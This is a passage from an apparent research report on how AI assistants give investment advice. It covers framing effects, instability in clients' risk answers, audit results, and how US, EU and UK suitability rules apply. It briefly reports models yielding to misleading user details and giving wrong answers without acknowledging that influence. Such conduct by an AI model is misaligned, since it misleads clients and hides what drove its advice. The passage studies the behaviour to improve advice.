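Tak and colleagues also prompted models to adopt an emotion before choosing. A model told to feel even mild fear stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds. Assistants aren't usually told to be afraid, but clients do write to them in a panic when markets fall, so it is worth testing whether a client's fear has a similar effect on advice. A cautious response might be right for a frightened client, since her fear is evidence of her risk tolerance, but not if it made the assistant disregard everything else she had said.

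### The same odds in different words

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether framing changes the advice models give. In one request, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain.

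Across seven models and 240 scenarios, the answer differed between the success and failure versions of the prompt in 32.4 percent of cases. That figure pools scenarios about finance, health, education and careers, and consumer law. Only 0.63 percent of cases were full reversals between "yes" and "no". Most of the other changes were from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure, or from "yes" to "uncertain".

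The seven models varied widely in how often they changed their answers. GPT-4o-mini did so in 63 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 33 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 percent. All are older than the models in today's leading assistants.

Chance variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational wording, answers to different versions disagreed 34.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for answers to the same version.

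The models' sensitivity to wording is partly defensible, because people who mention the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser would notice. The startup request also leaves out how much the investment might earn, how much the client could lose and when she needs the money, so "uncertain" is a good answer to either version. A model that says yes is assuming the missing facts, and if its answer changes with the wording, its assumptions depend on the wording. A human adviser who noticed the client's worry could ask about it before recommending anything.

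The wording mattered more when success was unlikely. The models also rated the risk of each proposal from 1 to 5. Mentioning failure raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, but by only 0.11 when it was 80 percent. Wording should therefore have less effect on how models judge a fund with an 80 percent chance of not losing money, though even a small effect could matter for a client for whom the fund's suitability is borderline.

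Zhang and colleagues also found that rewriting the prompt to give both probabilities in one sentence cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of chance variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing only reduced the rate to 22.8 percent. A provider could rewrite questions automatically before they reach the model. This would make the advice more consistent, but the advice could still be unsuitable because the rewriting wouldn't add a deadline that the client left out.

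### Clients who push back

A client may also argue with advice she doesn't like. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested whether an investor's enthusiasm weakens a model's warnings. Seven models gave advice in 3,360 conversations about twelve investments, ranging from index funds to outright frauds. In half the conversations, the investor was keen from the start. In later messages the investor pressed further, for instance by claiming that they had done the research or that other people were investing.

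The models performed well. On a scale from 0 to 5, their first warnings about the riskiest group, the frauds, averaged 4.64 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. They switched to endorsing an investment in 9 of 3,350 observations. GPT-4o mini performed worst. Its warnings fell by an average of 2.3 points after the first round of pressure, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Powdthavee also put 1,201 people in the adviser's role. Before any pressure, they endorsed frauds 13 to 14 percent of the time, while the models never did.

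Fraud is easier to judge than suitability because a fraud is bad for every client. Powdthavee's low-risk group included a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the models gave almost no warnings about it. That is fine for someone saving for retirement, but the fund would be a poor place for most of a house deposit needed in three years. A researcher could test whether models resist pressure over suitability by having a client state that deadline and then insist on the stock fund anyway.

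Background information about the user may also be more dangerous than open disagreement. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with definite answers about company accounts. GPT-5.2 got 87 percent right, and it did no worse when the user rejected its answer or proposed a different one. The researchers then added invented details of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 49 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83 to 24 percent. In about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's errors, its response did not acknowledge the influence of the user's details.

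The effect on GPT-5.2 was smaller when the details came from a memory tool, the setup closest to the stored memories in ChatGPT's finance feature. GPT-5.2 got 79 percent of answers right in this setup, but 90 percent of its wrong answers did not mention the influence of those details.

Zhao and colleagues wrote these details to mislead, and a user's preferences are irrelevant to what a company earned last year, but they are relevant to a portfolio. An assistant that remembers that a client likes growth stocks should take that into account. The danger is that it gives this preference more weight than her deadline without telling her. That would fit Ross and Lo's finding that stated risk tolerance dominated most of their models' portfolios, but Zhao and colleagues did not test portfolio advice.

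### From a model's choices to its advice

One plausible interpretation of these results is that models favor the long term by default and therefore advise clients as though they had decades to invest. The same network produces both the model's own choices and its advice, and when a client doesn't give a deadline, the advice has to assume something about it.

In a study of actual advice, Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower to people who mentioned financial hardship, but a share in stocks only about 1 point lower. Someone in hardship may well need her savings soon, and an adviser who considered that would probably reduce the stock share by more. A long default horizon would explain why GPT-5.2 reduced it so little.

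Other explanations work just as well and don't require the model to have a time preference of its own. Hardship might reduce how much a person can save each month, while the money she does save is still for retirement. A high share in stocks for a 35-year-old could also come from her age, from investment advice that is common in the model's training text, or from the model relying heavily on her risk rating.

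The deadline test also counts against the strongest version of the story. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum in 94 percent of cases with no deadline and in none with a deadline of one to five years, so plainly stating the date completely overrode its default. If this carries over to advice, the woman is at much greater risk when she doesn't mention the house.

A model's default horizon could therefore shape its advice when the client gives no deadline, or pull the advice away from a deadline the client has stated. These two effects need separate experiments.

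To find out what horizon a model assumes when a client gives no deadline, a researcher could describe the same client four times, with deadlines of three, ten and thirty years and with no deadline. Suppose the model recommends 15 percent in stocks at three years, 45 percent at ten, 65 percent at thirty, and 63 percent with no deadline. It is then treating the client who gives no deadline as if she had nearly thirty years. This would not show why the model assumes that horizon. To test whether the model's own preference is the cause, the researcher would have to change that preference and see whether the assumed horizon changed too.

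Steering could test whether a model's own time preference affects its advice, because it changes the model's tendency without changing the client's description. A researcher could steer a model toward the short term, confirm that its own choices had shifted, and then ask again for the same client's portfolio. The researcher would also need to check that steering had not simply made the model more cautious about risk. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not give to outsiders. With closed models, a researcher could compare many of them to see whether those with longer default horizons recommend more stocks to clients who don't state a time horizon. That would be weaker evidence, since models differ in many other ways.

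A researcher could test whether a default overrides a stated deadline by steering a model toward the long term and asking it to advise someone like the woman with the deposit, with safe products among the choices. If the model then recommended putting a larger share of her money in stocks, its default would be affecting the advice despite the facts she had given. The researcher would have to repeat each request and vary the order of the products, because an effect of the order could otherwise be mistaken for a preference about time.

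No published study appears to have done either experiment in full. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured models' defaults and found a way to shift them, but did not ask for client portfolios. The Schwab questionnaire study recorded models' answers as investors, but also did not include a client. The audits by Ross and Lo and by researchers at Bond University collected recommendations but did not measure the models' own choices. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated GPT-5.2's time preference from its advice, so the estimate cannot show what caused that advice.

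## What happens when the same client answers twice

People asked the same question about financial risk twice often give different answers, even when little else about them has changed. An assistant that bases its recommendation mainly on that answer will then give the same person different advice. In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues measured how much the advice changed by giving seven language models real people's repeated answers.

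### How steady the answers are

The main data came from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the Federal Reserve interviewed the same American households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, interviewers asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take when saving or investing. The four possible answers ranged from substantial risk for substantial returns to no risk. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41 percent of them chose a different answer the second time. Only 7.5 percent moved by two or more levels.

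The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Researchers often look for about 0.8 when they repeat a test after a week or two, according to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*. A high correlation is much harder to get over two years, and these two years included the 2008 financial crisis, which gave some people good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely moved, which suggests that the crisis did not push everyone in the same direction.

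In the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, 171 people in Switzerland and Germany rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then did so again six months later, with no crisis in between. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36 percent of participants changed their rating by two points or more.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-rated attitudes to risk, meaning that about 61 percent of the variation between people was not random error. Tasks in which people choose between gambles had a reliability of only 0.25, so replacing self-rating questions with such tasks would probably make clients' answers less reliable.

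In 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority reported in *Assessing suitability* that nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools it reviewed could misjudge a customer in some circumstances. In some cases, changing one answer moved a customer into a higher risk category. The regulator also criticized a firm that simply asked customers to pick a number from 1 to 10, because the firm and the customer might not mean the same thing by a 7. These comments come from a draft that the regulator later finalized with only minor changes, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*.

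### Two answers for each of 800 households

Bakshi and colleagues wrote short profiles of 800 households from the American survey, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each profile gave the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one answer. Every model received two versions of each profile, identical except that one had the 2007 answer and the other had the 2009 answer. The model had to reply with the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks. To see how much replies varied by chance, the researchers also sent identical prompts twice for 200 of the households.

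The table gives the results in percentage points of recommended stock share.

| Model | Retest swing, all households | Average change where the answer changed | Average change when the same prompt was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
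| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The retest swing is lower than the figures in the second column because it includes the people, a majority, who gave the same answer both times and got nearly the same advice. For someone with $60,000, a change of 30 percentage points moves $18,000 into or out of stocks. Chance variation in the models' replies explains little of these changes. They happen because the models rely heavily on stated risk tolerance, as Ross and Lo also found.

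The profiles gave no deadline, so the models could only estimate a client's horizon from her age. If the profile included a deadline, her risk answer should matter less, as it does in the set-aside calculation for the house deposit. Nobody has tested whether including one would reduce how much the advice changes when the same client answers twice.

Rewording the prompt made little difference to the swing, which is how far advice moved when the client's answer changed. For 100 households, the researchers told the models to act as fiduciaries in the client's best interest, rewrote the profile in the client's own voice, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. Each model's swing changed by between -1.4 and +2.5 points, though the rewordings could still have raised or lowered the advice itself. Reducing the randomness of the models' replies by setting their temperature to zero had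 no detectable effect either. With the Basel–Berlin participants, the rating alone moved advice by 11 to 18 points.

### Why younger clients get less stable advice

Averaged over the seven models, the retest swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 for those 60 and over. Younger people change their answers more often. In the American survey, 53 percent of eligible people under 40 changed theirs, against 34 percent of those 60 and over. The models also respond more strongly to a young client's answer. Each step on the 0 to 10 scale moved the recommendation by 8.4 points for clients under 40 but by 5.2 for those 60 and over, because the models recommended only about 55 percent in stocks to the older group even at a rating of 10.

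Future wages enlarge the effect of risk aversion in Choi and colleagues' rule, so it is partly defensible for the models to respond more strongly to a young client's attitude to risk. But future wages also enlarge the effect of a careless answer. If a 35-year-old rates her risk tolerance at 8 in March and 6 in September, the models would typically recommend a stock share about 17 percentage points lower the second time, a difference of about $10,000 on a $60,000 deposit. Both recommendations would probably put too much in stocks for the woman who needs her money in three years.

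Poorer households also had larger swings, at 17.1 points for the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 for the top third. But they were younger on average, and once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education, they could no longer detect an effect of wealth. The profiles excluded people with less than $5,000, so the audit doesn't cover the poorest savers.

### How far advice should move

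Some movement is right, because the answer does contain information about the client. To estimate how much, the researchers adapted a formula from Truman Kelley's 1927 book on educational measurement. It treats the client's answer, x, as her true attitude plus random error, and estimates the attitude as

m + L(x - m), where L = (q - R^2) / (1 - R^2)

Here m is the answer the other facts in her profile would predict, q is the reliability of the question, R^2 is the share of the variation in people's answers that those facts explain, and L is the weight to give her own answer.

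In the American data, q is 0.47 and R^2 is 0.21. True attitudes account for 0.47 of the variation in answers, and error accounts for the other 0.53. The facts in the profile already predict 0.21 of the variation, all of which comes from attitudes. That leaves 0.26 from attitudes and 0.53 from error, so L is 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33.

Suppose the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4, and a client's age, income and wealth predict a 2. If she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. If she answers 2 next time, the estimate falls to 2. A change of one level in her answer should therefore change the adviser's estimate by a third of a level. A model that raises its recommended stock share by 27 percentage points per level would then change its advice by about 9 points if it used the estimate, rather than the 27 it would if it used her answer directly.

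This calculation requires knowing how strongly a model responds to a client's true attitude, and nobody can observe that attitude. A model might already discount the answer in its ordinary replies, and discounting it again would set the benchmark too low. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test, telling the models that answers to the question are very reliable, and treated the models' response to that prompt as their full response to attitude. Five models reacted to ordinary answers at least 96 percent as strongly as to these supposedly reliable ones. Claude Haiku reacted 89 percent as strongly and Claude Sonnet 77 percent, whereas the formula recommends 33 percent. By this benchmark, the models' retest swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large.

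The swings themselves are direct measurements, but calling them excessive depends on five assumptions:

- The answer equals the client's attitude plus error, and the error is unrelated to the attitude.
- The error is also unrelated to the other facts in the profile.
- The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two rounds measures the reliability of the question.
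- A model that is told the answer is very reliable stops discounting it, and does not lean on it harder than it otherwise would.

The fourth assumption is doubtful, since people who lost jobs in 2008 may really have become less willing to take risk. If some of the changes were real, the question's reliability is above 0.47 and the excess is smaller. At a reliability of 0.6, close to the average that Bagaïni and colleagues found for self-ratings, the swings are 1.6 to 2.2 times the benchmark. At 0.8, they are 1.3 to 1.5 times the benchmark for six models, and Claude Sonnet's swing is statistically indistinguishable from it. The third assumption, that the four answers are equally spaced, matters less. When the researchers dropped it, the swings were still 2.0 to 2.7 times the benchmark.

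A model could meet the benchmark without giving good advice. For example, a model that told every client to hold 50 percent in stocks would have a retest swing of zero.

### Warnings and extra questions

Bakshi and colleagues first tried adding a warning to the prompt that about four in ten people change their answer within a couple of years. The warning cut the retest swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models, but by only 1.4 in GPT-6.1 Sol. It also shifted the advice toward a generic middle portfolio. Clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to hold an average of 22 percent in stocks instead of 4, while the recommended stock share for the two most adventurous groups fell by 6 to 8 points.

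With the warning, the models relied less on the risk answer and mostly more on age, which reveals nothing about a planned house purchase.

The researchers also gave the models the Basel–Berlin participants' answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. This reduced the swing in most models, but it made different people's portfolios more alike by about the same proportion. It also lowered the average recommendation by 6 to 12 points. The three questions were about particular products, so a well-designed set of questions about attitude might do better.

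Averaging a client's answers to several questions should give a more reliable score than a single question does. A standard formula predicts that averaging three equivalent questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, gives a reliability of 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference* reports that when researchers on the Basel–Berlin study combined 39 measures into a general risk score, scores taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. Few clients would complete 39 measures to open an account. *Trusting Clients' Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores* (Hartnett, Gerrans and Faff, 2019) suggests a less demanding approach, in which an adviser checks how widely a client's answers vary within a single questionnaire and surveys her again if they vary a lot.

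*PreFER* (2026) describes a robo-adviser that recommends an investment, asks the client to score it, updates its estimate of her risk aversion and repeats the process until she is satisfied. The method allows for noisy scores. It estimates only her risk aversion, so somebody would still have to ask when she needs the money.

### One clarifying question

A human adviser who saw two different answers on file would ask the client which one she meant. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 households, showing each model the client's 2007 answer as her previous one and a new answer one level away. The adviser in the conversation asked whether the difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one scripted reply, the client said she had picked the wrong statement and her attitude had not changed. In another, she said she had reconsidered and meant the new answer.

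A good adviser should revise the recommendation after the deliberate change but not after the mistake. The table gives the average change in recommended stock share across the seven models.

| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
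| The clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The same question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The warning halved both the unwanted movement and the response to a real change, because a model cannot identify which clients made a mistake from a general statement about unreliable answers. The clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted movement and preserved the response to a real change. The last row suggests that the models benefited from the information rather than the conversation itself.

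This was an easy test because the client said outright which answer was correct, and the model only had to follow her. The researchers also wrote the question, so the test does not show whether an assistant would notice the discrepancy and ask about it. A real client might say she isn't sure, or defend her latest answer because she has just given it.

### When steadier advice overrides the client

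A client with $60,000 who refuses all risk would have about $2,400 in stocks under the models' ordinary advice and $13,200 with the warning. If stocks fell by a third, she would lose $4,400 with the warning instead of $800 without it. Her answer alone doesn't show whether the warning corrected a misreading of the question or the models ignored a preference she really held.

Bakshi and colleagues attribute the pull toward the middle to how the models read the warning, but their own formula has a milder version of the same problem. If a client's circumstances predict level 2 and she answers 1, for no risk, the formula puts her attitude at 1.67. A model that adds 25 percentage points of stocks per level would then give her about 17 points more in stocks than her answer alone would. The formula is right on average for people like her, but her own answer may be accurate. The Financial Services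 Authority listed as poor practice a method that failed to filter out customers who were unwilling to lose capital.

Recommending *less* risk than a client says she will accept is different. An adviser can believe the woman's 8 out of 10 and still keep her house deposit out of stocks, because she cannot afford the loss. An adviser who doubts the rating can ask her again.

The researchers recommend that companies test how their assistants handle a returning client's old and new answers. The main audit and its checks cost only about $98 in fees. The tests were in English and used single prompts, except for the scripted exchange. They measured what the assistants recommended, not whether any client lost money.

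### Asking twice about the deadline

Nobody has run the same audit on a client's time horizon, but clients' answers about it may be unsteady too. Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Question Design Matters*, an SEC staff paper, found no validated standard question about planning horizons. They asked 5,175 Americans which period mattered most in planning their saving and spending, and varied only the list of possible answers. About 17 percent of people reported a horizon of more than a year when the options ran from less than a week to longer than the next year, compared with about 71 percent when the options ran from a year or less to longer than 20 years.

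That question concerns planning in general, and someone who knows when she will buy a house might answer a question about that purchase more consistently. *Financial Planning Horizon* (2014) also suggests that answers to this kind of question may reflect a person's situation, so some answers may change between interviews because the situation has changed. Even small changes can matter. Zimmerman and colleagues cite one firm's questionnaire on which a client who reports a horizon of 4.5 years gets only bonds and similar investments, while one who reports 5.5 years could get 40 percent in stocks.

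In a horizon retest, a researcher could ask several hundred savers what their money is for, how much of it they must have, when they will need it and how long they could wait, then repeat the questions two weeks later. Few plans change in two weeks, and the second interview could identify those that had. The researcher should ask for a date, such as "spring 2029", because an answer of "three years" should become "two and a half" after six months even if the plan stays the same. Some savers could choose from short-range options in one round and long-range options in the other, which would separate the effect of the answer options from ordinary inconsistency.

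Each model would then receive two versions of every profile, identical except for the date, with savings accounts and short-dated bonds among the available products. Repeating some prompts exactly would again measure chance variation. The researcher would also need cases in which the deadline really changed, such as a purchase brought forward from six years away to three, because a model that ignored deadlines would have no swing and would seem steady.

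Discounting an unreliable answer would be much more dangerous for time horizon than for risk tolerance. Suppose people of 35 typically invest for thirty years, and a system gives a client's own answer a weight of 0.33 and the typical horizon a weight of 0.67. When the woman says three years, the formula gives an estimate of about 21. If her answer seems unreliable, the assistant should ask her for the date she will need the money.

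## How frame-sensitive advice would be judged under the rules

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about advice that changed with a client's wording, but existing standards give fairly clear answers in most situations if a regulated firm provides the assistant. Suppose a broker or registered investment adviser offers one to the woman with the $60,000 house deposit. Suppose also that the assistant names a fund whenever it suggests a percentage, because a percentage alone is not regulated advice in the EU.

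### The argument from reasonable basis

The argument against advice that depends on wording is short:

1. A firm may recommend an investment only if it has a reasonable basis, in the client's profile and the product's features, for believing that the investment suits her.
2. The way she words a fact is not part of her profile.
3. Therefore, a recommendation that would have been different if she had put the same facts in other words lacks a reasonable basis.

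The need for a reasonable basis is uncontroversial. FINRA quotes SEC staff guidance that brokers and advisers can give advice "only when they have a reasonable basis" for thinking it is in the client's best interest, even if they have dealt properly with their conflicts of interest. The EU and UK tests are worded differently but also require the recommendation to follow from the client's objectives and finances.

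The premise about wording holds only when the wording gives the adviser no new information. Under Regulation Best Interest, the profile includes anything the client discloses in connection with the recommendation, and she can disclose something through her choice of words. A client who asks about the chance of losing money may be more worried than one who asks about the chance of keeping it. The premise also doesn't cover a changed answer to a risk question. If the woman says 8 in March and 6 in September, her file contains two different facts, and advice that follows the latest one has some basis in her profile. A critic of that advice would have to argue that it relied too heavily on an unreliable answer.

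The weakest part of the argument is the step to its conclusion. Two different portfolios can both be defensible, and Regulation Best Interest does not require a broker to find the single best investment. Suppose a broker compares two index funds, judges them equally good and recommends the one that comes first alphabetically. The broker still had good reasons for recommending that fund, even though the choice between the two was arbitrary. Similarly, a client's wording might explain why she received one suitable portfolio rather than another, without making either unsuitable.

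This reply works only if somebody has established that both portfolios are defensible. A broker who tosses a coin to choose between a stock fund and short-dated bonds, without checking either, has no reasonable basis for the recommendation, even if the coin picks the bonds. We can judge a human adviser's basis by what the adviser knew and believed, but when an assistant gives the advice, the belief has to be the firm's. Nobody at the firm read the answer before the client did, so the firm's basis can only be what it already knew about how the assistant behaves, from its tests and the limits it built in.

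A better conclusion is that the firm needs good reason to think its advice will stay within the defensible range however the client words the same facts. This is an inference from the rules, and a lenient regulator might look only at the answer the client received. The width of the range also matters. The firm could advise someone saving for a distant retirement to hold 35 or 65 percent in stocks without a breach, but the range for the woman with the deposit is much narrower.

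### Two defensible answers

Suppose the woman mentions her deadline before her risk rating and the assistant recommends 5 percent in a stock fund, with the rest in short-dated government bonds. If she mentions the rating first, it recommends 12 percent in stocks. A one-third fall in stocks would cost her $1,000 with the first portfolio and $2,400 with the second. A competent adviser could defend either portfolio if the woman understood that she might end up slightly short.

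American, EU and UK regulators would almost certainly accept both recommendations. European supervisors might still question the firm's methods, because ESMA tells firms to assess client information "in a consistent way irrespective of the means used to collect" it. That guideline mainly concerns different ways of collecting information, such as an online form and a meeting, but a supervisor could reasonably apply it to two phrasings of the same message.

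The difference matters more if the same client gets both answers. Once she holds 5 percent in stocks, advice to hold 12 percent is a recommendation to buy another $4,200 of the fund. If changes in her wording led the assistant to switch her between the two portfolios every month, at a cost of 1 percent per trade, she would pay about $500 a year. Her whole deposit would earn only about $1,200 at 2 percent interest. EU and UK firms would have to show that the benefits of each switch exceeded its costs, which they could not do here. An American broker could also violate the rule against excessive trading, even though each portfolio was acceptable on its own.

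### One answer outside the range

Suppose she asks whether to put 70 percent of the deposit in a stock fund. If she writes that this has a 23 percent chance of leaving her with less than $60,000 after three years, the assistant advises against it. If she writes instead that it has a 77 percent chance of leaving her with at least $60,000, the assistant tells her to go ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that complete reversals like this are rare, but a firm with many clients would eventually produce some.

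If she receives the approval, the firm has probably broken the rules in all three jurisdictions, because she has no other savings and could not absorb a $14,000 loss and still buy the house. A regulator could reach that conclusion without knowing about the other message. But the other message would undermine the firm's best defense, that it used professional judgment in deciding she could take the risk, because its own assistant also gave the opposite answer on the same facts.

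The breach is clearest in the EU and the UK, where ability to bear losses is a separate condition. The UK's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. In the United States a breach is likely but less certain, because no rule sets a maximum share of stocks and the SEC has brought few suitability cases against automated advisers. The firm would point to her score of 8 out of 10. It would have a much better defense if her file showed that her parents had promised to cover a shortfall or that she could postpone the purchase.

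A client who receives only the warning has nothing to complain about. The firm's system is still faulty, though, and once the firm knows this, it has to act before another client receives the approval.

### A deadline she never gave

Suppose a client writes only that she is 35, has $60,000 and rates her willingness to take risk at 8 out of 10. If the assistant recommends putting 70 percent in a stock fund without asking what the money is for, it has in effect assumed a long horizon.

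Making a recommendation based on an assumed time horizon would almost certainly breach the EU and UK rules, which forbid a recommendation when the firm lacks necessary information. ESMA says that the need to fund a future commitment, such as a property purchase, is one example of what may affect the assessment. It accepts that age is relevant to the investment horizon, but a firm cannot learn from a client's age alone when she will need her money. The recommendation would still breach the rules if the assumption turned out to be right.

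An American firm has more grounds for a defense, since brokers may sometimes skip a question if they have a documented reason to think the fact irrelevant. But a firm whose assistant never asked about the time horizon would have no such reason on file. A breach is therefore likely for a broker, and about as likely for an adviser, who must make a reasonable inquiry before advising.

The assistant could state its assumption, for instance that the advice is for money she won't need for ten years. That is better than a silent guess because she may notice if the assumption is wrong. But a firm should not rely on it. ESMA says that disclaimers do not change how it classifies the service or assesses a firm's compliance. American regulators would probably ask why the firm had not designed the assistant to ask for a fact it could identify as missing. The safer approach is to ask when she will need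 the money and give general information until she answers.

### Money that would arrive too late

The assistant might also use the right deadline but recommend something that can't pay out by then, such as a private equity fund that returns investors' money after seven to ten years. However she worded her question, that fund would be unsuitable for a deposit she needs in three years. A firm that recommended it would have misunderstood either the product or her need for cash, and all three sets of rules cover both mistakes. A breach is more certain here than in the other four cases.

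Some products are less clear because they usually allow withdrawals but may limit them. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that investors in Blackstone Private Credit Fund asked to redeem about 10 percent of its shares in the quarter that ended on June 30, 2026. Such funds typically allow redemptions of about 5 percent a quarter. If a fund met half of each request, the woman asking for her $60,000 would get $30,000 in the first quarter, $15,000 in the second and $7,500 in the third. After a year she would still be waiting for $3,750.

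A firm would have a weak case that the fund was compatible with her deadline. She could start withdrawing early, but her access to the money would depend on how many other investors wanted to leave at the same time. ESMA specifically warns firms not to let other risk scores offset a product's liquidity risk, so a low chance of default or a steady price would not make up for that uncertain access. American rules have no such specific warning, but a broker who knew the sum and the date would struggle to explain the choice.

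### A real change of mind

Sometimes advice ought to change with the wording. Suppose she first writes that she has to have $60,000 by the spring of 2029, and a month later that $60,000 would be nice. "Nice" suggests she could manage with less. If she could buy with $50,000, the earlier set-aside calculation would raise her share in stocks from 3 to 11 percent if she is averagely cautious, or from 6 to 21 percent if she is bolder.

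An assistant that ignored the change would be failing to consider something she had disclosed, but one that reacted to a single softer word might be inventing a new objective. The obvious step is to ask her for the smallest sum she could still buy with, since the models Bakshi and colleagues tested can separate real changes from mistakes when the reply is clear. If she confirms the lower figure, the firm can almost certainly update her profile and recommend a different portfolio in any of the three jurisdictions. It is harder to say how plainly she must express the change before the firm may act on it.

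European firms also have to consider why a client has changed her answer. ESMA warns that a firm might induce a client to revise her profile so that an unsuitable product appears suitable. It suggests checking for frequent revisions and for revisions just before a recommended investment, and passing suspicious cases to a control function. A chat assistant adds a risk, because a client who wants the stock fund can keep rephrasing her message until the assistant recommends it. The firm should count those attempts and tell her when a new answer has moved her into a riskier profile.

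### Careless firms and careful firms

A language model cannot be negligent in law, so the question is whether the firm that released it was at fault. For an American investment adviser, the main antifraud provision is section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, which a firm can violate through negligence alone. In *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019), a federal appeals court confirmed that negligence is enough under section 206(2), but held that merely negligent conduct was not "willful" under a separate provision on misleading filings.

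Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. A firm could have predicted the kind of error its assistant made, even if it could not have predicted the specific answer given to one client. By late 2026 several published audits had shown that models change their advice depending on how a question is worded, rely heavily on a risk rating or fill in missing facts. A firm that tested for none of these problems would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

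The cost of testing matters too, because American negligence law often compares the cost of a precaution with the likely harm without it. Suppose that a firm has 10,000 clients who need their money soon, and that 1 percent of them put 70 percent of a $60,000 deposit in stocks because of a bad answer. If stocks then fell by a third, those 100 clients would lose $1.4 million in total. Even if the chance of such a fall were one in twenty, the expected loss would be $70,000. An audit like Bakshi and colleagues' costs about $100 in model fees. Staff time would add much more, but the comparison would still count against a firm that had not tested.

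Suppose a firm tested the assistant thoroughly, limited what it could recommend and monitored its conversations, but one client still received unsuitable advice. Under section 206(2), the firm could plausibly argue that it had taken reasonable care. An EU or UK firm would have a harder time, because its liability would depend on whether the recommendation met the client's needs. Its precautions would probably mainly reduce its penalty.

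The SEC does not need to prove intent to show that a broker breached Regulation Best Interest. The care obligation refers to reasonable diligence, so evidence of testing would help a broker too. It would help much less if the tests had revealed the problem and the broker had released the assistant anyway.

### Evidence when answers vary

The most important evidence is what the assistant told the client. If nobody kept the conversation, an investigator can ask the same question again, but the new answer may differ. Even if repeated attempts all gave the same answer, they would show only what the assistant tends to recommend.

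Repeated runs can help show why the client got her answer. Suppose an investigator sends the woman's original message 50 times and gets 20 unsuitable recommendations, but gets only 2 in 50 with a neutral rewording. Her wording evidently contributed, and the firm could easily have found the problem. If each version instead produces 1 unsuitable answer in 50, there is no sign of frame sensitivity, and her answer may have been bad luck. But the firm might still be at fault, because a 2 percent failure rate would affect about 200 of 10,000 similar clients.

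To run this comparison fairly, the investigator needs everything the assistant received, which may include hidden instructions from the firm, stored memories, account data and web pages as well as the visible messages. A remark from last year that the client likes growth stocks might have affected the advice more than anything she typed that day. The investigator also needs the same version of the model, which its supplier may have withdrawn by then. A firm that can't preserve access to old models should at least keep its test results for each one.

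The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence of what drove the recommendation. Ross and Lo point out that a model can produce fluent, coherent recommendations while using very little of a client's profile, which makes this fault hard to find by spot-checking.

Existing record-keeping rules cover much of this. The SEC requires registered advisers to keep written communications about their recommendations and advice, generally for five years. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. In the EU, ESMA wants records that let a firm work out later why it gave advice, even if the client never acted on it. The records must also show how the firm interpreted a client's information to arrive at her risk profile. This is straightforward if the firm uses a table of scores, but if it uses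 a language model, it would have to record both the conversation and the facts the model extracted from it.

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a public statement on retail investment services, adds the data sources, the algorithms, any changes to them and clients' complaints about AI to the records a firm should keep. Complaints are worth keeping with the logs because a client may notice before the firm does that her advice has changed. All these records contain sensitive financial information, so the firm also has to protect them.

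### What a client could recover

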